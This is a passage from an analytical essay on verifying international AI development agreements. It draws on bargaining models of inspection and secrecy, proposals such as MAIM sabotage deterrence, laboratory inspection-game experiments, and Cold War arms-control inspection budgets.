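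In the example, A* can be at most 5.72. A gets 5 from a conflict with a closed B, so the secrets it learns can be worth at most 0.72. Suppose those secrets help A as much as they hurt B, and that inspections reveal them in proportion to the share of attempts they detect. The next table varies how much inspections would reveal if they detected every attempt.

| Secrets revealed at full detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
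|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | no limit | yes |
| 1 | 22% | 72% | yes |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | yes |
| 3 | 30% | 24% | no |

In the last row, inspections deter B only if they catch at least 30 per cent of attempts, but a detection rate above 24 per cent reveals so much that A would do better to attack. No inspection regime can therefore make a deal work, even though both states could be better off with one. With these payoffs, deals become impossible once full detection would reveal secrets worth more than 2.6.

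The deterrence requirement rises down the table because A needs a larger share to keep it from attacking, which leaves less to reward B. The obstacle in the last row is thus partly that A cannot commit to ignoring what its inspectors learn.

Coe and Vaynman find that when inspection reveals no useful secrets, some deal is always possible, however tempted B is, and monitoring never has to be perfect. They assume that conflict always destroys value, so avoiding it always leaves something to share, and A can share it by conceding more on the disputed issues. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a deal is not always possible, because a state that values winning highly enough prefers the race. If national leaders value winning a race to superintelligence that highly, they would not reach a deal even if inspections revealed nothing but compliance.

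### Money and secrets come out of the same gain

Coe and Vaynman leave out the budget for monitoring because they consider it "typically negligible" compared with the costs of arming and conflict. They argue, for instance, that inspectors could have watched every possible weapons site in Iraq for far less than the war cost. They accept that a large enough budget could prevent a deal by itself, but suspect this is rare.

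Gan's invented fee, by contrast, takes more than half of the gain from cooperation at the start. Coe and Vaynman's assumption is easier to defend if the alternative is war than if rivals expect a peaceful race and see only a modest benefit in avoiding it.

Suppose inspections in the example also cost money, and count the whole future bill as a single sum. The deal then holds only if the bill and the secrets together are worth at most 0.72. If inspection reveals nothing, the states can spend the full 0.72. If it gives A secrets worth 0.6, they can spend only 0.12, and a larger bill would end the deal even if they could otherwise have afforded it easily.

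### Which technologies are hardest to control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies on two scales that affect how much an inspection reveals. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

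| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

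Nuclear material is a useful comparison for AI. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted this partly because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell, which has few agreements, a "dead zone". The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing system of verification. Military secrets were only part of the difficulty in verifying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends that data-centre inspections cover only the largest clusters.

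Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because it will probably look like civilian AI until someone examines the code, and because it is spreading through both armies and economies. This is a forecast, not a finding from their data, which cover weapons and exclude components such as microprocessors.

Compute is easier to control than AI software, at least on the first scale. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and scarce equipment. But the same cluster may serve research, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the military, so anyone who examines its work closely could learn about all of them.

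How hard an agreement is to verify therefore depends on what it restricts. A ban on new data centres above a certain size is closer to a limit on warships, because a rival can look for the buildings from outside. A ban on certain training runs in existing data centres is closer to a limit on biotechnology, because the permitted and forbidden work happens on the same machines. A limit on what AI systems are capable of would be harder still to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method detects the harm an AI system might do before it happens.

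States can also change how hard a technology is to inspect. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. Once it moved its missiles into silos, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Governments could similarly keep military and intelligence work out of the data centres they open to inspection. Inspectors would then see fewer secrets. But the governments would need other computers for that work, and rivals would want to know where those were.

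### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an AI agreement harder to reach. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and bans such runs unless they are monitored. A joint secretariat would receive records of chip use and ask for access when something looks wrong.

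Each record might reveal little, but a series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival that combined the records with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements might estimate when the next model is due, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. The rival can also keep the records and analyse them again years later with better systems. A leaked training method would do a different kind of harm by shortening Gan's response window.

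In Daley's account, these problems make one another worse. A government that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the fear of spying. A better monitor can therefore reduce the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

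The bargaining example shows when this would happen. Suppose full detection would reveal secrets worth 2, which allows a deal. If better analysis doubles both the violations and the secrets that A can find from the same visits, the range of workable detection rates does not change. If it doubles detection but triples the secrets, full detection would reveal secrets worth 3, and no deal is possible. If it improves detection faster than spying, the room for agreement widens. Daley does not measure whether detection or spying is improving faster for AI, so his argument shows only that better analysis could rule out a deal.

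The danger also comes mostly from information that a state hands over. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools for watching a rival without its consent make agreements more likely, because the rival is exposed to them whether it signs or not. If AI analysis of satellite images raised A's unaided detection rate to 20 per cent in the example, the states could do without inspectors. But technology that helps a state hide its activities makes agreements less likely, because it increases the need for intrusive checks.

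### Proving compliance and nothing else

The obvious reply to Daley is that inspectors could use methods that prove a state complied and reveal as little else as possible. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but each state has to trust the monitor to report any cheating it finds and to keep out the other's spies.

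*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* sets a stricter standard, called "demonstrable control". The inspected state must be able to confirm what an instrument can collect and what it did collect, without relying on the inspectors' word. Researchers have worked on such methods for nuclear warheads, including ways to show that two objects are the same without revealing their design. Daley wants a similar guarantee, which he calls "filterability", for a whole AI agreement, but says nobody knows whether it can be achieved against a hostile state.

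*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which an international technical body would pass all its data, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and each would judge compliance for itself. Neither government would have to trust the body's conclusions, but each would see everything the inspectors learned about the other.

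The tests so far are encouraging but limited. Daley reports that recent work measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that can produce signed evidence of what ran inside it. The pilot's report put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, based on Nvidia's measurements, and found that the main expense was legal agreements and code review.

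That supports Coe and Vaynman's view that money is a lesser problem, at least for a single evaluation. But the evaluators could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the evidence. This may be good enough for an evaluator that has Google's cooperation. The Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof that the company had complied.

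Rival states would need equipment that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device to record the traffic entering and leaving an AI cluster for later checking, but the design is schematic.

A filter cannot protect a secret that is the evidence of compliance. For example, if two states have to declare where their large data centres are, each gives the other a list of targets.

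### Watching from outside and threatening sabotage

States could avoid this exposure by monitoring rivals unilaterally, with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, and threatening to respond to what they find. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in early 2025. It is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect that a capable state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expected this, none would try for dominance.

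This resembles Coe and Vaynman's deal without inspectors, and it too works only if A's intelligence is good enough, given what B could gain by cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists some sources of such intelligence, including intercepted communications, financial records that reveal chip rentals or hiring, and interviews with researchers. It also notes that arms treaties from SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons, to New START forbade the parties to interfere with each other's monitoring. States that relied on threats alone would not have this protection for their monitoring.

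Critics doubt that states would have good enough intelligence about rivals' AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. Mistakes would also do more harm than under an inspection agreement, because nobody can undo an attack on a harmless project.

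*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence, including the threat of sabotage, as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If states protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and according to the paper that would be dangerously unstable. The paper also predicts that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently.

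MAIM also involves some disclosure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend transparency into data centres, which could prevent an attack based on a false suspicion. But a state under threat of sabotage has more reason to fear what visitors might learn about its power supply, cooling or network security. In the bargaining example, the threat raises the value of the secrets that inspections reveal and can make an inspection agreement impossible.

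Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would be drawn to sabotage anyway, and that the right measures can turn this impulse into stable deterrence. If they are right about the impulse, governments negotiating inspections would have to assume that their rivals were already looking for targets, even if no one had adopted MAIM as a policy.

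## Laboratory experiments on inspection and costly monitoring

The models above mostly assume that each side works out its best choice and expects its rival to do the same. Social scientists have tested that assumption by having people play inspection games and repeated dilemmas for money. Most of the players were students, who earned about €20 or less on average and decided alone, with no ministry or electorate involved. Cheating in one round gave no player a lead in the next. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to penalties and to the price of information, but not what a government would do if one successful violation could put it permanently ahead.

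### Bigger penalties do reduce cheating

In the single-visit inspection game, a bigger penalty makes inspectors visit less often and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged. Rauhut and Junker tested this on 196 people in Leipzig in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009). The players first earned money in a quiz. Half of them became citizens, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each citizen had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and received 10 for catching a thief.

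Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners. A thief who got caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

The table sets the equilibrium rates beside what the players did. The observed figures give the range for the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | Observed, low penalty first | Observed, high penalty first |
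|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low penalty | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high penalty | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low penalty | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high penalty | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher penalty cut theft by about 20 percentage points, whichever penalty came first. Inspection also fell, by about 10 to 17 points, but the theory predicted a fall of 63 points.

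Many players made choices that lost them money. When inspectors check 40 per cent of the time and the penalty is 25 points, a thief loses 5 points on average, yet citizens still stole in a third to a half of cases. Rauhut and Junker roughly reproduced the observed rates with simulated players whose decisions were half calculation and half chance. They conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully strategic.

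The simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment, since enough randomness will pull any rate towards 50 per cent. The players also had only 15 rounds to adjust to each penalty. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), which seems to use the same 196 subjects, found that people learn slowly in inspection games. An inspectorate and a government that face each other for decades have much longer to adapt, and might get closer to the equilibrium.

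The closest test of inspection cost is Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*. In this experiment with 200 subjects, Rauhut gave inspectors stronger incentives to inspect. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of the inspector's cost to its reward, so raising the reward has the same predicted effect as lowering the cost. Theory predicts less theft and no change in inspection. Theft fell, but inspectors also inspected more.

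If the result also holds in reverse, expensive inspection would do more damage than the theory implies. Cheating would rise, as the theory predicts, but inspectors would also inspect less often and so miss a larger share of it.

Weak deterrents may even backfire. In Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, subjects could steal from another participant, and the experimenters varied the penalty and the chance of detection. Subjects who faced stronger deterrents stole more than those who faced weaker ones, except when the deterrents were very strong. Selfish subjects behaved as deterrence theory predicts, so the increase must have come from the others. Some people who would have behaved decently apparently stopped doing so when they faced a modest threat. We can only guess whether officials resent inspection in the same way, but the possibility is one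 reason to be wary of a token inspection regime.

### Inspectors who keep looking at a loss

The subjects who played citizens and inspectors in Leipzig kept changing partners, which rival states cannot do. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, kept 178 subjects at the University of Nottingham in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. In each pair, an employee chose every round whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose whether to inspect.

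An employee got 20 points for working, 35 for shirking without an inspection and 15 for shirking with one. Inspection cost the employer 15 points but saved a wage of 20 if the employee was shirking. In the equilibrium of a single round, the employer inspects with a probability of 75 per cent and the employee shirks with the same probability.

Employers inspected 70 per cent of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only 46 per cent of the time. At that rate, inspecting left the employer on average about 6 points worse off in the round than not inspecting. Employers inspected anyway, and got more work from their employees than the one-round equilibrium predicts. This resembles the advantage an inspector gains by committing to an inspection rate in advance, although these employers could not commit to one. The result does not clearly refute the theory, because a repeated game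 between the same two people has other equilibria with less shirking.

In four further treatments, the employer could also spend up to 5 points a round on a fine or a bonus. Each point spent lowered or raised the employee's earnings by 3 points. Selfish employers would never use either, so the single-round predictions stay at 75 per cent.

| What the employer could add | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
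| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| A fine, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% |
| A fine at any time | 55% | 29% |
| A bonus, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% |
| A bonus at any time | 32% | 15% |

The threat of a fine reduced shirking more than receiving one did. When employers could fine only after inspecting, employees shirked less overall than in the treatment without fines, and employers inspected somewhat less. But employees who had just received the largest fine shirked again in the next round 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those who had escaped a fine. Bonuses reduced shirking when employers paid them. Employees who received the largest bonus without being inspected shirked in the next round only 2 per cent of the time.

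The bonus results seem to favour bargains like the one Stafford and Trager propose, in which the leader rewards the laggard for staying out of the race. But the results depend on employers learning from their own earnings, even without inspecting, whether the employee had worked. An inspection only gave them grounds to withhold the wage. Arms control lacks this feedback, so a government that rewards a rival without inspecting may unknowingly reward cheating.

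### Cooperation survives bad information

Repeated dilemmas between equals have no inspector, so each player has to judge the other from the information the game provides. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under three conditions. In the first, each player saw exactly what the other had done. In the second, both saw the same unreliable signal of it, and in the third, each saw a private unreliable signal. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three.

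When signals were unreliable, players adopted more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage that false signals would otherwise have done. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, the cartel starts a price war whenever the price falls below the trigger.

In the laboratory, a player who overlooks a real violation loses only a few points and can retaliate later. In an AI pause, a government that overlooked the first warning could lose part of the time it had to respond. Governments that feared a breakout would find it harder to be lenient, so this experiment probably overstates how well an agreement between them would tolerate noise.

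Who receives the information also matters. In *Tit for Others' Tat*, two pairs played separate prisoner's dilemmas, and each player saw what the other pair did but not what their own partner did. The effects were fairly weak, but monitoring by the other pair did not adequately replace monitoring by one's partner. The other pair could respond only in its own game, so the experiment is weak evidence about an inspectorate that reports its findings to the injured party.

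### What happens when the price of looking rises

In *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017) varied the price of information. They put 240 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Hamburg, into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 22 points a round and could contribute up to 20 to a common pool. Each point contributed paid 0.4 points to every player in the group, so a contribution benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. If all four contributed the maximum, each finished the round with 34 points, compared with 22 if nobody contributed.

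Players then saw what the others had contributed, but each figure had a 50 per cent chance of being correct. Before contributing, they could pay to raise that chance to 75 per cent, or pay twice as much for certainty. After seeing the figures, they could punish one another, at a cost of 1 point for every 3 they took away. Certainty cost 0.4 points in the cheap treatments and 2 in the expensive ones, or about 3 and 17 per cent of what full cooperation was worth to a player. In half of the groups, before deciding what to contribute, everyone could see who had bought better information.

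| Price of information | Purchases visible to others? | Average purchase (2 = certainty) | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | no | 1.04 | 14.7 |
| Low | yes | 1.18 | 15.3 |
| High | no | 0.62 | 12.7 |
| High | yes | 0.47 | 9.4 |

If all the players were selfish and knew it, they would buy no information, punish nobody and contribute nothing. These players did much better, but when the price of information rose fivefold, they bought about half as much and contributions fell by about 4 points on average. Contributions fell even though, at the higher price, certainty for every player would have used up only a sixth of the gain from cooperation. In the earlier repeated-game illustration, an agreement between calculating players survived until monitoring used up half of the gain.

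The size of the fall in contributions is uncertain. When purchases were secret, the higher price lowered contributions by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the fall came from groups in which players could see what others bought, and at the higher price those players could also see that hardly anyone was buying.

Visible monitoring was associated with higher contributions. For each extra step of accuracy that the other three players bought on average, a player contributed 2.4 points more, or 1.3 more after allowing for the previous round's contributions and punishments. Part of this association may come from cooperative groups that would have monitored and contributed more anyway. Still, the result suggests that a public inspection budget can reassure the parties, and that cutting it can alarm them.

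The players also cared about certainty. In 95 per cent of cases they bought either complete accuracy or none, although they could have bought partial accuracy at half the price. Those who bought none punished someone in only 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 45 per cent for those who paid. Nicklisch and colleagues note that in earlier experiments without the option to buy accuracy, players often punished cooperators by mistake, and the power to punish did little for cooperation or even reduced it.

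*The Manhattan Trap* predicts that imperfect checks will be good enough for states that fear the race. People who can buy certainty evidently see little value in a check that is wrong a quarter of the time. States may not be able to get certainty and might prefer an imperfect check to none, but they could be just as reluctant to act on its results.

Players in the Hamburg experiment kept buying information when they had less to punish. Their purchases fell by 27 per cent between the first and second halves of the game, while punishment fell by half. This result is more encouraging than the theory, in which players who expect compliance stop paying to check.

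### Records that few people paid to read

Camera and Casari (2018), in *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, found no benefit from paid monitoring. Their 120 subjects played in groups of four, and a computer paired them randomly and anonymously in each round. The seller in each pair could keep a good, leaving both players with 8 points, or hand it over, leaving the seller with 2 and the buyer with 20. Each round had a 93 per cent chance of leading to another. Since players would sometimes sell and sometimes buy, they all gained if everyone always handed the good over.

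One set of groups had no monitoring. In a second set, a seller could pay 1 point to see how the buyer had behaved as a seller in the previous six rounds. In a third set, a buyer could pay 1 point to record the seller's action, and later sellers could read the record for free.

| | Cooperation | Gain over no cooperation (out of 12 points) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 48.2% | 5.78 |
| Pay to see a record | 49.4% | 5.69 |
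| Pay to report an action | 37.5% | 4.01 |

Sellers paid to see a buyer's record in only 12 per cent of cases. When they did, a buyer with a mostly cooperative record was about 40 percentage points more likely to receive the good. Buyers filed reports in about a quarter of cases. They reported cooperation twice as often as defection, although reporting only defections would have been the cheaper way to keep everyone cooperating.

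The result for reporting is less secure than the 11-point difference makes it seem, because Camera and Casari's test counts 50 groups in each treatment, even though the same 40 people made up those groups in different combinations. The result is still consistent with Kamei and Nesterov's *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, in which most subjects reported what their partners did, and cooperated successfully, when reporting was free. Charging for reports strongly discouraged subjects from making them.

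Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all of Camera and Casari's treatments, even without monitoring, but the players lacked confidence that the others would choose it. Gan's countries lack this confidence too, even after they have signed an agreement.

Camera and Casari suggest that groups of strangers may need enforcement as well as information. Sellers in their experiment could punish a defector only by withholding the good from whomever they met next, who might be innocent. In Hamburg, players who paid for certainty could punish the person responsible. Two rival governments are more like the Hamburg players in this respect, since each knows whom to blame once it has established a violation.

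## Budget records: what arms control inspection has cost

Coe and Vaynman think the money spent on inspection is usually negligible, while Gan assumes it takes more than half the gain from cooperation. Government accounts record what real inspections have cost.

### What Washington expected to pay

In 1990 the United States was close to completing five arms agreements that would let foreign inspectors onto its bases and American inspectors onto Soviet ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the agreements would cost the American government, in millions of 1990 dollars.

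| Agreement | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), on long-range nuclear weapons | 410–1,830 | 100–390 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) treaty, on tanks, artillery and aircraft | 105–780 | 25–100 |
| Two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions | 85–200 | 50–100 |
| US–Soviet Chemical Weapons Agreement | 45–220 | 15–70 |
| Total | 645–3,030 | 190–660 |

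The estimates cover more than verification. Destroying American missiles, bombers and silos makes up about 60 per cent of START's one-time cost. The office also counted the pay of soldiers already in service and flights by existing military aircraft, because it wanted the full economic cost, roughly what a private contractor would charge. It left out satellites, whose budgets were secret. It also left out the $3.4 billion or more needed to destroy old American chemical weapons, a step Congress had ordered before the talks made progress.

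The office expected the agreements to save the United States about $9.2 billion a year, nearly all of it from smaller forces under START and CFE. Spreading the one-time costs over ten years gives a yearly cost of $0.25–0.96 billion, or about 3 to 10 per cent of the savings. Counting the value of greater security as well would lower that percentage. But the office acknowledged that the fading Soviet threat might have led to many of the same cuts anyway, in which case the treaties would have saved little.

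The full savings might also take about five years to arrive, while most of the one-time costs would fall in the first two or three. A pause of two or three years, like the one Gan models, would leave much less time to recover the start-up costs.

### What the inspections actually cost

Inspections cost less than the budget office expected. In *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (1996), the physicist Allan Krass compared the office's estimates with later spending. The best record came from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The budget office had expected inspections of Warsaw Pact bases to cost $10–20 million over a decade. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later put the figure at $7.5 million, or about $60,000 a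 visit. Each country also kept permanent monitors at one of the other's missile plants. The budget office had expected this to cost the United States $30–50 million a year, but the auditors put it at $12.4 million in 1989 dollars.

CFE followed the same pattern. The budget office's estimate averaged $35–178 million a year over ten years. The United States spent $60.2 million in fiscal 1992 and $38.5 million in fiscal 1993, including the cost of destroying its own equipment, a task it then completed. Krass expected the long-run cost to fall below the lowest forecast.

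Some of these savings were real, because NATO allies formed joint inspection teams and inspectors watched only the beginning and end of a tank's destruction. But part of the gap comes from accounting, since the American inspection agency's budget left out the cost of most of its military staff. Destroying weapons was not especially cheap, either. The United States spent $128 million destroying its 846 INF missiles, near the top of the budget office's range of $55–135 million.

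Governments also saved money by agreeing to less verification. The budget office had assumed that START would put permanent monitors at four or five plants in each country, the largest annual expense in its estimate. The final treaty provided for one. Governments seem to have cut permanent monitoring because of its cost, or because they judged it poor value, but they still agreed on a treaty.

### Being inspected often costs more than inspecting

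The Congressional Budget Office separately estimated what the United States would pay each year to receive inspectors and to send its own. The next table totals these costs in millions of 1990 dollars, excluding shared costs such as management.

| Agreement | Receiving inspectors | Sending inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 21–40 | 11–22 |
| START | 61–285 | 28–82 |
| CFE | 11–50 | 6–32 |
| Nuclear explosions | 10–25 | 15–40 |
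| Chemical weapons | 7–22 | 7–30 |

Under the first three treaties, receiving inspectors costs more than sending them. The host has to escort inspectors, cover unrelated equipment, rehearse inspections and sometimes stop work. For a visit to a suspected site in the United States, the office estimated staff and travel at $35,000–115,000, but interrupting production at a factory could cost another $100,000 to $5 million. Under the nuclear testing treaties, however, the inspecting side pays for nearly everything except lodging.

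Much of what a host spends on inspection goes to protecting secrets. Soviet monitors lived beside a missile plant at Magna, Utah, and the United States reportedly spent about $100 million to stop them from eavesdropping on nearby communications. That was more than eight times the later combined yearly cost of permanent monitoring at Magna and its Soviet counterpart. Budgets include this spending on protection but omit the harm from secrets that inspectors learn anyway. Krass doubted that anyone in the American government had weighed that harm against what American inspectors learned.

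Poorer parties have found cheaper ways to inspect. The Soviet Union sent many inspectors on scheduled Aeroflot flights, which gave the Americans more warning, and relied on visual checks at Magna. At the Soviet plant, the Americans installed an X-ray machine that cost about $40 million, including development. After the Soviet Union broke up, Congress provided $400 million a year to help the successor states secure and dismantle weapons, so a richer party can pay some of a poorer one's costs if it wants the agreement enough.

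### International inspectorates

The longest-running inspection system belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. By June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39 per cent of the IAEA's operational budget. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by the 2024 workload gives a little under €57,000 per activity and about €130,000 per location, including analysis and headquarters costs.

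These sums are tiny beside military budgets, but governments have been reluctant to pay them. In the mid-1990s the agency's safeguards budget was about $70 million a year, of which the United States paid about $18 million, or 0.007 per cent of what it spent on its armed forces. The budget had barely grown in real terms since 1984, although the number of facilities was rising by about ten a year. According to Krass, inspection work fell from 11,000 to about 9,500 person-days a year between 1990 and 1994, and the share of facilities where the agency fully met its inspection goals fell from 83 to 68 per cent.

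The International Atomic Energy Agency now safeguards a record amount of nuclear material, but its member states rejected a 2026 budget that would have kept pace with inflation and froze the total instead. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, on the draft budget for 2027, warns that safeguards will probably need more money. Inspectors in game-theoretic models have trouble justifying inspections that find nothing, and real inspectors seem to have the same trouble even when inspections cost little.

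Treating states equally adds to the cost. An international inspectorate cannot openly single out the states it suspects, so it spends the most where there is the most nuclear material. In the 1990s, about 60 per cent of the safeguards budget went on inspecting Germany and Japan, and at least 85 per cent went on inspecting countries that Krass judged to pose virtually no threat.

Krass also reported forecasts for two other systems before they began work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was expected to need $150–250 million a year. Monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, atmospheric and radiation sensors, would cost about $100 million to set up and $60–80 million a year to run. Verification would be a small part of the cost of restraint for the test ban. The US Department of Energy planned to spend $3.6–4.0 billion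 a year on keeping its warheads reliable without testing them, about 50 times the annual cost of monitoring, although it would have done some of that work anyway.

### Is the money negligible?

Krass put the total American cost of arms control in the mid-1990s at about $1 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of the $260 billion military budget. This total excluded the destruction of chemical weapons but included research, export controls and aid to the former Soviet republics. His annual figures for the treaties themselves add up to $228–330 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the military budget.

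These figures exclude unilateral monitoring. American intelligence agencies have refused to estimate how much of their budget goes on checking treaties, and during the Cold War officials treated satellites as free because the country would have flown them anyway. On Krass's assumption that a tenth of the budgets of the main satellite and signals agencies went on arms control, unilateral monitoring would add $1 billion and bring the total to 0.8 per cent of military spending.

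But a small share of the military budget can still be a large share of a particular treaty's value. One estimate put the cost of monitoring the INF treaty at $490 million over thirteen years, and destroying the American missiles brings the total to $618 million. The auditors estimated that abandoning the Pershing II missile programme would save about $1.2 billion by 1995. Ignoring differences in price years, the treaty's costs were about half of that saving. They were a smaller share of the treaty's total savings, and a much smaller share of its value if one also counts the removal of Soviet missiles.

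The nuclear testing treaties were a worse bargain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* (1991) reported that the two countries had limited the power of their underground tests for fifteen years without formal verification. Ratification then added elaborate checks to limits they already observed, and the Congressional Budget Office expected no savings. The checks relied on a cable buried near the bomb, which measured the explosion's power by how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. Supporters claimed a margin of error of 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for distant seismic stations. Krass argued that the extra precision had almost no military value, since a Soviet planner could not have known how an oversized test would register on American instruments. A pause in testing then made most of the expense unnecessary.

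So Coe and Vaynman are right about major treaties between large military powers. Their claim is weaker for a treaty that saves little money or adds little security, because even a modest inspection cost can exceed the treaty's benefit.

### More sites and faster detection

Inspection costs more when there are more sites to inspect. The Congressional Budget Office reasoned that the world had three to five times as many chemical factories as the United States and the Soviet Union together, so a worldwide ban on chemical weapons might cost three to five times as much to verify as the agreement between those two countries. It thought the United States was unlikely to pay more than $500 million a year. Even that estimate assumed that inspectors would visit only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of plants able to make chemical agents each year.

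Faster detection multiplies the cost again, because inspectors must visit each site more often. The table below applies the INF treaty's unit costs to an invented agreement covering 100 sites. It uses $60,000 per visit and $6.2 million a year for each site with permanent monitors, which is half the $12.4 million annual cost of monitoring two plants.

| Inspection of each site | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
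| One visit a year | $6 million |
| One visit a month | $72 million |
| One visit a week | $312 million |
| Permanent monitors | $620 million |

The comparison is rough because the cost of visits leaves out the host's expenses, while the cost of permanent monitors includes some of them. A real inspectorate could also visit a random sample of sites. Still, permanent monitoring of all 100 sites would have cost only about 0.2 per cent of American military spending in 1990.

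Watching everywhere at once is much more expensive. The budget office calculated that eight evenly spaced radar satellites in one low orbit could watch a given place for three or four hours, then lose sight of it for eight or nine. Continuous coverage of the whole Earth would take about 32 satellites at an altitude of 500 kilometres, or 15 at 1,000 kilometres. The United States was then thought to have only two or three imaging satellites in orbit. Building, launching and supporting the larger fleet would add $5–15 billion a year in 1990 dollars. The upper end of that range exceeds the $9.2 billion a year that all five agreements were expected to save. Information has since become cheaper. By 1996, Krass reported, better sensors and computers allowed nearly ten times as much data to be collected without more satellites.

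### The treaties missing from the accounts

These budgets come from agreements that governments considered affordable enough, or nearly affordable enough, to sign. Any agreements that verification costs prevented would have no inspection budgets to include. The low average therefore cannot show that cost rarely stops a treaty.

Measures that negotiators considered and dropped provide some evidence about the missing cases. During the CFE talks, negotiators rejected permanent monitoring of arms factories mainly because European governments feared for their technical secrets and arms exports, while factories in the United States and Canada would have been exempt because they lay outside the treaty's area. These concerns mattered more than the cost of inspectors.

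Money may matter more for biological weapons. Even breweries and yogurt plants could be used to make biological agents, and Krass expected worldwide inspection to be extremely expensive and still unreliable. Governments instructed the experts studying possible checks for the Biological Weapons Convention to consider the cost, but the convention has no inspectorate, so there is no budget to show what such checks would cost.

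## The treaty record: what rival states agreed to and could check

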